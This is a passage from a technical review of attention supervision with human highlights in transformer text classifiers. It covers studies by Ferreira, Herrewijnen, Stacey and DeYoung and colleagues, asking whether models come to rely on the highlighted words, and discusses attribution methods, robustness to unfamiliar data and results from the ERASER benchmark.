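| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
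| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 64.8 |

Without supervision, top-layer attention favoured unhighlighted tokens, with an AUC of 35.6. Joint training on attention raised this to 78.6, but scores from other attribution methods barely changed. DecompX with the classification head went from 58.5 to 58.4, and rollout and input-times-gradient moved by 0.1 at most. The attention map alone is therefore not good evidence that the classifier had learned to use the highlighted words.

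ALTI is the exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues call this rise small, but it is about twice the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. It is still weak evidence of greater reliance, because ALTI is calculated partly from the top layer's attention weights. Changing those weights would cause some of the rise even if the information behind them stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues also trained classifiers on the attention loss alone, without sentiment labels. The AUC for these classifiers was 78.2 with ALTI and 52.0 with DecompX with the head. ALTI can therefore produce high agreement for a network that has never learned to classify anything.

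Two further checks support the main result. The first compared each method's word rankings for classifiers trained with and without attention supervision. Rankings also differ somewhat between two unsupervised classifiers with different seeds, so Ferreira and colleagues used the correlation between such pairs as a benchmark. For every method except top-layer attention, the rankings for supervised and unsupervised classifiers agreed about as well as those for two unsupervised ones. The second check measured agreement with the highlights layer by layer, and only the top layer had improved.

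Joint training on the global methods barely improved even those methods' own scores. Rollout's AUC rose from 27.9 to 28.7 and that of input-times-gradient from 50.7 to 53.8. The reason is that joint training left rollout's explanation loss at 0.064, whereas training only to match the highlights brought it down to 0.032. Equal weight on every word of a 25-word sentence with five highlighted words also gives a loss of 0.064, and SST-2 sentences average about 25 tokens. For top-layer attention, the loss was 0.030 with training only on the highlights and 0.040 with joint training, so joint training came much closer to the minimum.

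### Forcing the explanation loss down

Joint training balances two aims, and Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ by classification loss, which favours versions that put little effort into matching the highlights. To find out what happens when a classifier has to match them, they changed the problem to:

minimise L_class, subject to L_expl ≤ b

They set the bound b close to the lowest explanation loss that training on that loss alone could reach. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to train on L_class + μ(L_expl − b) and adjust the nonnegative multiplier μ during training. μ rises while the explanation loss is above the bound, which gives more weight to matching the highlights, and falls once the loss is below it, which gives more weight to the labels. They kept only versions of each classifier whose explanation loss on development data was less than 10% above its bound.

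With top-layer attention, the constraint raised the attention's AUC further, to 87.6, but DecompX's AUC fell slightly, both with and without the head. A weak attention loss therefore doesn't explain the result of joint training. Even when top-layer attention matched the highlights about as well as it could, the DecompX scores showed no sign that the classifier relied on the highlights more.

With rollout, all the other methods moved toward the highlights. DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3 without the head and from 58.5 to 76.9 with it. Agreement also improved in the lower layers. These results show that DecompX can detect a large change, which matters for interpreting the failure of top-layer supervision.

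The change only partly carried over to other kinds of text. On the 50 highlighted Yelp reviews, the score for DecompX without the head rose from 60.3 to 67.9, less than a third of the gain on SST-2.

Ferreira and colleagues say that constrained training on input-times-gradient also affected all the other methods. The effect is hard to see in DecompX with the head, their only check that follows information all the way to the label. Its AUC rose from 58.5 to 61.3. Its average precision, which is a better measure when few words are highlighted, rose from 59.8 to 60.4, with a standard deviation of 4.9 between runs. Training was also unstable, and only about one run in three reduced both losses. Using a global method therefore does not guarantee that supervision will affect the prediction. Rollout may have worked better because its loss acts directly on the attention weights in every layer, whereas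 input-times-gradient depends on how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, which training can alter without changing much of what the classifier computes.

A classifier can also have high agreement on DecompX while labelling texts badly, because the score indicates only how far the output depends on highlighted words. Classifiers trained on the rollout loss alone scored 77.1 on DecompX with the head, slightly above the 76.9 for those also trained to classify.

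### What the top-layer loss leaves free

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the classifier continues to process unhighlighted words in its lower layers, which the top-layer loss does not directly constrain. An unsupervised classifier already mixes information from the whole text in these layers, and the loss does little to discourage this. Their description of the model as hiding these computations therefore need not imply intent.

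They support this with the gradients. Rollout's map at layer l depends on its map at the layer below:

a_l = ρ(h_l, h_{l−1}, a_{l−1})

h_l stands for the vectors in layer l and ρ for the rollout calculation. The derivative of a_l with respect to the model's parameters θ includes the term (∂ρ/∂a_{l−1}) × (∂a_{l−1}/∂θ). The second factor contains a similar term for layer l − 2, and so on down to the first layer, so the loss acts on the attention weights of every layer. For top-layer attention, a_l depends only on h_l and h_{l−1}, so its derivative does not contain this chain of terms.

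The top-layer loss still trains the lower layers, because the top layer computes its attention weights from their vectors. But it trains them only to make highlighted positions easy to find. The lower layers can mix information about "length" into the vector for "funny" without changing the attention loss, as long as the top layer still attends to "funny" as before.

As with SRA's supervised head, information can bypass the supervised attention through the residual connection. By the time the top layer computes its weights, the classification token may already contain enough information to decide the label. Attention is also only one part of each layer, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that attention weights are unfaithful because the other parts can strongly affect how information mixes.

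Even within the top layer, the loss can be low while most of the attention is on unhighlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues followed earlier work in multiplying the attention weights by 100 and applying a softmax before comparing them with the target, which exaggerates small differences. For example, in a 25-word sentence with five highlighted words, each highlighted word might have an attention weight of 0.07 and each of the others 0.0325. The unhighlighted words would hold 65% of the attention before the rescaling but less than 9% after it. The loss would be about 0.007, well below the lowest average of 0.030 that training reached. The AUC would be a perfect 100, since every highlighted word has a higher weight than every other word.

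A low attention loss shows that the top layer ranks highlighted positions above the others, but it does not constrain what the predictor uses. The vectors at highlighted positions can contain information from anywhere in the text, and the classification token may not depend on them. Supervising rollout blocks more of the ways unhighlighted words can affect the prediction, and it measurably changes what the classifier depends on. But rollout ignores the size of the vectors and everything that happens outside attention, so even a low rollout loss can't rule out the influence of an unhighlighted word, whereas deleting the word before the predictor processes the text does.

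The rescaling also complicates the comparison between local and global methods, because Ferreira and colleagues describe it only for top-layer attention. Joint training may have worked so much better on top-layer attention than on rollout partly because small changes in top-layer attention were enough to reduce the attention loss. When the researchers varied λ from 0 to 100, the attention loss for rollout fell only at much larger values. At high values, both methods' attention losses approached their minimum, but the classification loss increased, more sharply with rollout.

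### Accuracy on other kinds of review

Researchers had reported that training on highlights helps classifiers perform better on out-of-domain data, and they usually attributed the improvement to greater reliance on the highlighted words. The F1 scores below, in per cent, make that explanation doubtful.

| Training | SST-2 development | SST-2 test | Zaidan's film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
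| Labels only | 92.95 | 94.36 | 91.01 | 94.41 | 91.20 | 83.89 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 93.56 | 94.33 | 93.10 | 95.09 | 91.87 | 84.10 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 93.41 | 94.45 | 90.59 | 94.52 | 90.65 | 83.38 |
| Constrained, rollout | 90.78 | 91.11 | 89.56 | 92.40 | 89.19 | 81.44 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 90.64 | 91.59 | 75.80 | 88.99 | 83.35 | 79.95 |

Joint training on top-layer attention gave better averages on all four out-of-domain datasets, although the classifier did not seem to rely more on highlighted words. The largest gain, 2.1 points on Zaidan's reviews, came mainly from fewer bad runs, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. The extra loss may therefore make training more stable. A comparison with random tokens as attention targets could show whether this stability depends on the highlights.

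The gain disappeared when training enforced the constraint. Ferreira and colleagues' summary lists constrained top-layer attention as improving out-of-domain F1, but its averages are slightly lower than the unsupervised classifier's on three of the four datasets.

Constrained rollout, the training method that most clearly increased reliance on highlighted words, lowered F1 on every dataset, including from 92.95 to 90.78 on the SST-2 development set and from 94.41 to 92.40 on Yelp. Ferreira and colleagues interpret this as a disconnect between relying on highlighted words and performing well on unfamiliar data. The scores show no simple benefit from that reliance, but the largest fall, 3.3 points, was on the SST-2 test set, which comes from the same source as the training data. Out-of-domain scores fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the constrained classifiers were worse overall, not particularly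 on unfamiliar reviews.

Relying so completely on the highlights may also be a mistake. They leave out context that a classifier could use, and the target requires equal weight on every highlighted word, which Bao and colleagues argued is wrong for most texts. A looser requirement, such as keeping most of the rollout weight anywhere within the highlight, might reduce accuracy less. Ferreira and colleagues did not test one, though they suggest learning which layers and heads to supervise, or which highlights to use.

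Across training runs, neither F1 nor agreement with the highlights on SST-2 was clearly related to F1 on the out-of-domain review datasets. Agreement with the highlights on the out-of-domain reviews themselves did not predict it any better. A developer who picks the run whose explanations best match the highlights therefore has no reason to expect it to be the most accurate on unfamiliar reviews.

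### How far the result reaches

The study covers one pretrained model and one task. Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently, because the problem comes from the training method. The argument about lower layers applies to any transformer with several lower layers, but how much a classifier uses that freedom could well vary. The sentiment of a short sentence often depends on a few words, so tasks that require more context might give different results.

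The conclusion also depends on imperfect attribution methods. Rollout, the best target for training, explains an ordinary classifier poorly. On SST-2 with BERT, Ferrando and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.074 for rollout and 0.317 for ALTI, and a sufficiency of 0.270 for rollout and 0.044 for ALTI. This may be partly because rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal influence. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that context typically accounts for considerably less than half of a token's new vector after attention, so rollout probably overstates how much information tokens take from each other.

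DecompX has done best in tests that mask important words. When Modarressi and colleagues masked the words that each method ranked highest on SST-2, accuracy fell to an average of 40.8% with DecompX's ranking and 57.7% with ALTI's. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the method found words the classifier needed. Ferreira and colleagues also found that DecompX and ALTI did best in similar tests on their unsupervised classifier.

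But DecompX has to approximate the non-linear parts of the network. It replaces each activation function with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for the current input. The words' contributions then add up correctly, but the split between them can be misleading. Suppose a unit receives +3 from "funny" and −4 from "despite", and its activation function sets negative totals to zero. The output is 0, so the line is flat and DecompX gives both words a contribution of 0, even though the output would have been 3 without "despite". BERT-style models use a smoother function, which makes the effect less extreme, but DecompX can still understate the contribution of a word that suppresses another.

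Errors like this make absolute AUC values hard to interpret. An AUC of 58.5 could mean that the classifier relies heavily on unhighlighted words, or that DecompX ranks some words incorrectly. The comparison between training methods is more reliable because the same errors affect every row of the table. The main conclusion would be wrong only if attention supervision increased reliance on highlighted words in a way that DecompX, rollout and input-times-gradient all miss. However, all three responded strongly to constrained training on rollout.

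Ferreira and colleagues used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to validate the attribution methods on the unsupervised classifier, but did not report whether supervision changed the effect of removing highlighted or unhighlighted words. They could have tested reliance directly, without any attribution method, by deleting the unhighlighted words from each sentence and counting how often the label changed with and without supervision. The deletions would again give the classifiers unfamiliar input, but comparing the classifiers would reduce this problem.

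The result is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' success on GFBF, because their final classifier received all its input through one supervised attention layer.

Evidence from other transformers is also limited to accuracy. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* supervised attention in BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo and measured the effect on classification. It suggests that the loss may work better in BERT and ModernBERT because their tokens can attend to the whole text, while tokens in Pythia and GPT-Neo can attend only to earlier ones. Neither this explanation nor the accuracy results are enough to determine whether any of these models came to rely more on the highlighted words.

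## Human highlights compared with random tokens as attention targets

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used random tokens as attention targets and often got gains in robustness on unfamiliar text similar to those from human highlights. This tests the usual explanation for the gains, that human highlights teach classifiers to use better words, more directly than the results of Ferreira and colleagues, which also cast doubt on it. Human highlights worked better than random tokens when the training data contained a misleading shortcut, but the classifiers still depended on the shortcut.

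### Evidence that supervision improves robustness

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) studied the effect in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers trained on this task tend to learn accidental patterns, such as words in the hypothesis that happen to predict the label, and then do worse on other datasets.

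The training set has about 550,000 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, with highlights and short written explanations from annotators. In one pair, the premise describes a dog swimming and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping. The explanation mentions "dog", "sleeping" and "swims", so the target puts attention on those words. Stacey and colleagues averaged the targets from the highlights and the written explanations, and used squared error to supervise three attention heads in BERT's last layer. They chose these heads by supervising each head alone and seeing which ones helped most.

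The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column uses targets shuffled within the premise and within the hypothesis. This shuffling kept the amount of attention on each sentence the same but moved it to arbitrary words.

| Test data | Labels only | Human targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 78.84 |
| MNLI (average of two test sets) | 72.40 | 73.28 | 71.37 |
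| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | not reported |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | not reported |

The gains are small, but they appear on SNLI-hard (pairs that a classifier gets wrong when given only the hypothesis), MNLI (a separate dataset) and HANS (pairs on which simple rules about sentence structure fail). The gain on HANS is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there is no gain on ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset.

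Shuffled targets gave lower accuracy than no supervision, so the choice of words mattered here. When Stacey and colleagues supervised all twelve heads, the share of attention on the premise and the separator after it rose from 23% to 51%. That shift alone does not explain the higher accuracy, because the shuffled targets had the same division of attention between the sentences and did not help.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on SST sentences and on language inference, using 18 combinations of loss functions and ways of scoring words. No combination significantly improved accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, but many improved it on data from other sources. For example, supervising last-layer attention with mean absolute error left accuracy on SST about the same (93.9% against 94.2%) but raised it from 92.1% to 94.8% on Yelp and from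 89.8% to 96.2% on Zaidan's film reviews. These averages cover only three runs, and the unsupervised accuracy on the film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With 15 runs, Ferreira's team measured a much smaller gain on the same reviews.

Other results in *ER-TEST* suggest that the exact highlights matter less than one would expect. Targets that marked every word in a sentiment dictionary often worked about as well as individual highlights, though those words are still relevant to sentiment, so this isn't a random control. In experiments that supervised input-times-gradient scores, highlighting a random 5% of the training sentences gave higher out-of-domain accuracy than highlighting 15% or 50%.

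Joshi and colleagues also estimated that half an hour of highlighting, enough for 16 sentences, produced about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615 new sentences. The comparison overstates the benefit of highlighting, since the first new labels tended to lower accuracy, possibly because the new annotators judged sentences differently from the original ones. Still, 16 highlighted sentences seem too few to teach a classifier which words express sentiment.

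### An earlier warning from image questions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) had already shown that such gains can be misleading. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* examines two existing methods for training models that answer questions about images. Both train the models to be more sensitive to image regions that people considered relevant. They appeared to work well on a dataset whose usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. Accuracy rose from 40.1% to 48.2% with one and 49.1% with the other.

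Shrestha and colleagues then trained the models to focus on irrelevant regions, which gave test accuracies of 48.0% and 49.2%. Random regions that changed on every pass through the training data gave 48.1% and 49.2%. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to about 75% with the human cues, and at least as far with the irrelevant and random regions. The researchers concluded that the extra loss helped by making the models rely less on the most common answers in the training data. A penalty that used no image regions worked about as well.

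The human cues had some effect on which regions the models used. Among correct answers, the most influential region was more often a relevant one with human cues than with the alternatives. But even with human cues, that region was relevant for only 30% of correct answers with one method and 20% with the other, and accuracy was no different.

### Five losses and three kinds of target

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe random targets as an unexplored baseline for attention supervision, although Stacey's team had used shuffled targets, a close equivalent. Herrewijnen's team does cite earlier reports that models improved when trained to ignore informative tokens, including a thesis by Pieke (2023), *BERT, but Better*.

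They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, on Zaidan's film reviews, SST, HateXplain and VAST. The task in VAST is to decide whether a comment from a newspaper's website is for or against a given topic. Training sets ranged from 100 examples to the full dataset, and they ran each version three times.

As in Ferreira's study, the experiments supervised the attention weights in the top layer. They used squared error, absolute error, KL divergence and two other losses. "Attention mass" penalises all attention outside the target, while "order loss" applies only if a target token gets less attention than some token outside the target.

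Herrewijnen and colleagues chose the random targets by picking as many tokens from each text as the annotators had highlighted, avoiding highlighted tokens where possible. A third kind of supervision used a separate loss to encourage uniform attention over the whole text.

The table gives F1 scores for BERT trained on 500 film reviews.

| Loss | Film reviews, human | Film reviews, random | Yelp, human | Yelp, random |
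|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mass | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| KL divergence | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Absolute error | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Squared error | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Order loss | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Without attention supervision, BERT scored 0.74 on film reviews and 0.53 on Yelp. Uniform attention made almost no difference (0.73 and 0.53). Averaged over the five losses, BERT scored 0.89 on film reviews and 0.76 on Yelp with human highlights as targets, and 0.87 and 0.74 with random tokens. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on which words people had highlighted.

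The SST results are even stronger evidence of this. Annotators highlighted almost half of a typical SST sentence, about 10 of its 22 tokens. A random target that avoids those tokens has to use most of the remaining ones, so it is nearly the opposite of the human target. Yet with 500 sentences, BERT scored 0.86 to 0.88 with random targets, 0.87 to 0.89 with human targets and 0.85 without supervision.

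The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. Supervision helped most when there were few training examples, and out-of-domain scores improved on every dataset except HateXplain. Even on the film reviews, DeBERTa trained on the full set generalised worse with supervision, and its F1 on product reviews fell from 0.64 to between 0.35 and 0.54, depending on the loss and the target.

Some of the large gains in the table may also come from unstable training. BERT's score of 0.74 without supervision has a standard deviation of 0.16, and automatic tuning chose the highest learning rate available for that version. This affects the comparison with unsupervised models more than the one between human and random targets, because the paper lists a single learning rate for each loss.

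### A brake on overfitting

Herrewijnen and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training texts to find out why random targets help. With shuffled labels, a classifier can reduce its training loss only by memorising examples. BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps without attention supervision, and DeBERTa after about 70. Neither model converged with supervision, and the loss curves for human and random targets looked much the same.

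They conclude that the attention loss acts mostly as noise that hinders overfitting. Human highlights are not random, though, so it may be more accurate to say that the loss gives the model a second, difficult objective, which leaves it less able to memorise labels.

This could also explain why uniform attention did not help. If adding any attention loss were enough to prevent overfitting, the uniform target should have helped too. But a network can spread its attention evenly without distinguishing between words, whereas random targets differ from text to text and nothing in the text predicts them. The experiments do not test this explanation.

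Overfitting may also explain why Stacey's shuffled targets were harmful. Their training set had about 550,000 examples, while the largest here had 14,102. With so much data there is less overfitting to prevent, and attending to arbitrary words may only interfere with learning. The tasks and the choice of heads also differed, so dataset size isn't the only possible reason.

### SHAP scores did not follow the attention

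Herrewijnen and colleagues used SHAP to check whether classifiers relied more on highlighted words after supervision. They measured how well the SHAP scores agreed with the highlights for up to 100 test texts per dataset, using the same AUC measure as Ferreira's team.

For DeBERTa trained on all of SST, supervising attention with KL divergence and human highlights raised the AUC of the attention weights from 0.53 to 0.74. The AUC of the SHAP scores went from 0.57 to 0.56, the same as with random targets. On HateXplain, SHAP agreement rose from 0.57 to between 0.68 and 0.75 with human targets and to between 0.65 and 0.74 with random targets, so little of the change came from the highlighted words.

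These results fit the idea that supervision mainly changes the attention map. However, classifiers trained on ordinary datasets may already use sensible words, in which case training on human highlights can't improve them much.

### A shortcut made of punctuation

In the most informative experiment, Herrewijnen and colleagues gave the classifiers an unwanted shortcut to learn. They altered the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 film reviews. In the altered reviews, they replaced every full stop and question mark with an exclamation mark if the review was positive, and every full stop and exclamation mark with a question mark if it was negative. A classifier could then label these reviews correctly from punctuation alone.

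They tested each classifier on reviews with the same shortcut, on unmodified reviews, and on reviews with the shortcut reversed, so that positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. A classifier that ignores punctuation would do equally well on all three. Random targets never included exclamation or question marks, so they did not direct attention toward the shortcut.

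The table gives F1 scores for BERT with squared error loss and DeBERTa with absolute error loss, the loss that Herrewijnen and colleagues examined most closely for each model. The percentages are the shares of training reviews with altered punctuation.

| Model and target | Reversed, 25% | Reversed, 50% | Reversed, 75% | Unmodified, 25% | Unmodified, 50% | Unmodified, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
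| BERT, no supervision | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| BERT, human | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BERT, random | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, no supervision | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| DeBERTa, human | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DeBERTa, random | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

With 25% of the reviews altered, unsupervised BERT scored an F1 of 0.07 on reversed reviews, so it was following the punctuation almost every time. Human targets raised the F1 to 0.27, compared with 0.09 for random targets, but this is still much worse than the roughly 0.5 that random guessing would give.

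With 75% altered, human targets made a large difference on unmodified reviews (0.83 against 0.55 without supervision) and almost none on reversed ones (0.01 against 0.00). These results could both occur if supervision strengthened the words' influence but left it weaker than the punctuation's. Suppose a positive review's words add 0.2 to the score for *positive* without supervision and 2 with it, while reversed punctuation subtracts 5 without supervision and 4 with it. Supervision then raises an unmodified review's score from 0.2, which is barely positive, to 2. It raises a reversed review's score from −4.8 to −2, so the label is still wrong.

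DeBERTa depended less on the shortcut to begin with. With 75% altered, its score on reversed reviews rose from 0.05 without supervision to 0.20 with random targets and 0.37 with human highlights. On unmodified reviews, random targets did almost as well as human highlights.

The advantage of human targets was smaller with most other losses. With 25% altered, BERT using attention mass scored 0.23 on reversed reviews with human targets and 0.11 with random ones. The corresponding scores were 0.11 and 0.08 with KL divergence, 0.10 and 0.08 with absolute error, and 0.07 for both with order loss. In DeBERTa, random targets did slightly better than human ones with order loss (0.74 against 0.71).

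It is hard to judge how stable these differences are. Each score is the average of three runs. On reversed reviews at 25%, DeBERTa's standard deviation was 0.26 without supervision and 0.34 with random targets. The standard deviations printed for human targets are identical at 25%, 50% and 75%, which is probably a copying error. DeBERTa's squared-error results are also the same for human and random targets at every percentage, so they can't be used to compare the two.

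Varying λ gives better evidence that the highlighted words matter. When half of the reviews were altered and the targets were human highlights, a higher λ improved both models' scores on reversed reviews. Human highlights and random tokens both draw attention away from the altered punctuation, but only human highlights consistently draw it toward words that express an opinion, which probably explains why they weakened the shortcut more.

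### Why SHAP could miss the change

SHAP agreement barely changed in the punctuation experiment either. For BERT with squared error and 75% of the reviews altered, it was 0.54 without supervision and 0.55 with human targets, although F1 on unmodified reviews rose by 0.28. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that supervision may change the model's decisions only subtly, or that SHAP may be unable to detect nuanced changes.

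Summarising the SHAP scores as AUC could also hide a large drop in the classifier's dependence on punctuation. AUC depends on how highlighted tokens rank against all the others, and an average film review has 33 highlighted tokens and 456 others. Suppose 25 of the others are punctuation marks that initially rank above every highlighted token. If supervision moved all 25 below every highlighted token, AUC would rise by only 25/456, or about 0.055. If the marks became less influential but stayed at the top of the ranking, AUC would not rise at all. Comparing the punctuation marks' total SHAP contribution before and after supervision would have been a more sensitive test.

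The attention map was misleading in the opposite direction. In the same BERT experiment, the AUC of the attention weights rose from 0.49 to 0.69 with human targets. A user would see more attention on the words that people highlight, but the model still labeled almost every reversed review by its punctuation.

### Limits of the comparison

Herrewijnen and colleagues note that most of their datasets contain short texts with a high proportion of highlighted tokens. Attention supervision may have little effect on such texts because the model divides its attention among few tokens. Like Bao, they are concerned that annotators disagree and that human highlights may not suit a model. They add that annotators may leave out relevant words.

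The in-domain test set for VAST has only 21 comments, and the table of BERT's in-domain results for HateXplain repeats the SST figures, apparently by mistake. The clearest evidence therefore comes from sentiment analysis.

The punctuation shortcut is also unusually strong, since it appears at the end of nearly every sentence and perfectly predicts the label in the altered reviews. Human highlights might help more against weaker shortcuts, but they might help less if annotators highlight the misleading words themselves, as they could when a hateful post names the community it targets.

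## Hard selection trained on human highlights in the ERASER benchmark

In the punctuation experiment, BERT's attention moved toward the highlighted words, but its labels still depended on punctuation. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor doesn't receive punctuation outside the selected text. DeYoung and colleagues trained two designs of this kind on human highlights for ERASER, and also trained one of them without highlights. For that design, training on highlights usually brought the selections closer to the annotators' but changed the label scores by at most 1.4 points.

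ERASER did not test supervised attention. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) came closest to comparing it directly with hard selection in *UNIREX*, where they trained select-then-predict models and full-text classifiers on the same highlights. The full-text classifiers were far more accurate, but the select-then-predict models did so badly that the comparison probably exaggerates how much a mask reduces accuracy.

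### The datasets

ERASER puts seven existing English datasets into a common format. The last column gives the share of each text that annotators highlighted in the training data.

| Dataset | Task | Average tokens | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment raise, lower or not affect an outcome in a clinical trial? | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 6.6% |
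| Film reviews | Positive or negative? | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a question about a passage true? | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose one of five answers to a commonsense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 16 | 27.3% |

On the three datasets with the longest texts, the original annotators had marked enough to justify the label but not necessarily all the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark everything relevant in some or all of the test documents. This makes the test fairer to a model that finds extra evidence, but it also creates a mismatch with the training highlights. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) reports that highlights cover 9% of a film review in the training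 data and 31% in the test data. Even if every word it chose was right, a selector that learned to mark 9% of each review would have a recall of at most 0.29 and a token F1 of at most 0.45.

### Joint training and the pipeline

The joint model is Lei's select-then-predict model with an added cross-entropy loss on the highlights. The selector and the predictor each have their own BERT encoder, followed by a bidirectional LSTM. BERT needed too much computation for Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER, so DeYoung and colleagues used GloVe, a fixed set of word vectors, instead. The selector trains on the label loss and the highlight loss at once, and its selections can differ from the highlights where other words help the predictor. The team kept the version with the best label score on validation data, regardless of how well its selections matched the highlights.

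*Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2019) introduced both the pipeline and the Evidence Inference dataset. The pipeline splits a text into sentences, and its selector classifies each one as evidence or not. The original selector and predictor are small recurrent networks, while a later version, BERT-to-BERT, uses a separate BERT for each. The selector trains on the highlighted sentences and a random sample of other sentences, redrawn each epoch. The predictor trains separately, on the human-highlighted sentences rather than the selector's choices. For CoS-E and e-SNLI, whose texts are very short, the BERT-to-BERT selector classifies single tokens instead of sentences.

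### One trial report in the pipeline

Suppose a trial compared a drug with a placebo, and the question is whether the drug significantly raised, significantly lowered or did not significantly affect systolic blood pressure. Reports in Evidence Inference average 156 sentences, and medical doctors marked the evidence in them. In this invented report, they might have marked "Systolic pressure fell by 9 mmHg with the drug and 2 mmHg with placebo (p = 0.01)".

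During training, this sentence is a positive example for the selector, and a few random sentences from the report are negative ones. The predictor receives the marked sentence with the question and learns to answer "lowered".

At test time, the selector scores all 156 sentences of a new report that nobody has highlighted. It might give 0.94 to a sentence about blood pressure, 0.30 to "Headache was equally common in both groups" and 0.02 to a sentence about recruitment. If the selector keeps only the highest-scoring sentence, the predictor computes the label from the question and about 30 of the report's 4,761 tokens.

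If the selector chooses the headache sentence by mistake, the predictor will probably answer "no significant effect", and it cannot use the other 155 sentences to correct the error. The predictor was trained only on genuine evidence, never on irrelevant sentences. Training the selector on random negative examples makes its mistake more likely, because most of them will be easy to reject, such as descriptions of methods, and few will report a different outcome. But a user who read the displayed sentence would immediately see that it was about headaches, whereas a user looking at an attention map could not tell whether the blood pressure sentence had also affected the label.

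### Results with and without highlights

Each pair of columns gives the label score (accuracy for CoS-E, macro F1 for the others) and the token F1 of the selected text.

| Dataset | Joint, labels only: label | Token F1 | Joint, with highlights: label | Token F1 | BERT-to-BERT: label | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.708 | 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 | 0.000 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.134 |
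| Film reviews | 0.920 | 0.322 | 0.914 | 0.285 | 0.860 | 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.719 | 0.234 | 0.877 | 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.655 | 0.456 | 0.633 | 0.412 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.477 | 0.331 | 0.344 | 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 | 0.379 | 0.917 | 0.692 | 0.733 | 0.701 |

Training the joint model on highlights clearly improved its agreement with annotators on FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI. On film reviews, token F1 fell slightly but the phrase-level score, IOU F1, rose from 0.012 to 0.124, so the selector chose phrases more like the annotators' without finding more of their words.

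Without highlights, token F1 was zero on MultiRC and CoS-E. DeYoung and colleagues report that training had degenerated in these cases, which they attribute to the REINFORCE method. A selector that kept a whole MultiRC passage would get a token F1 of about 0.30, because its selection would include all the highlighted words. A score of zero therefore suggests that the selector kept almost nothing. Yet the label score on MultiRC was 0.648 without highlights, compared with 0.655 when training with highlights had raised token F1 to 0.456. The predictor also receives the question and the proposed answer, and it could apparently get most of its score from those. A good label score on such a dataset is therefore no evidence that the selected text contributed to the prediction.

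BERT-to-BERT did best on Evidence Inference and FEVER, where a single sentence often contains the answer. The joint model used only GloVe vectors on these datasets, so the gap reflects the encoder as well as the training method. On BoolQ, highlighted passages average 110 tokens and sentences average about 20, so a selector that kept one sentence from the right passage would have a token F1 of only about 0.31.

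On the other four datasets, the joint model predicted labels better than BERT-to-BERT. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this is because BERT-to-BERT can select only whole sentences, but that can't explain the results on CoS-E and e-SNLI, where BERT-to-BERT selects tokens. Joint training may have helped because the label loss could train the selector to include useful words that people had not marked. BERT-to-BERT's predictor may also have handled the selector's mistakes poorly because it was trained only on human highlights.

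### Why the benchmark is not a contest with attention

Soft attention scores tokens without selecting any, so the classifier always receives the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report soft attention in a separate table, where they use AUPRC to measure agreement with the human highlights and the word-removal tests to measure faithfulness.

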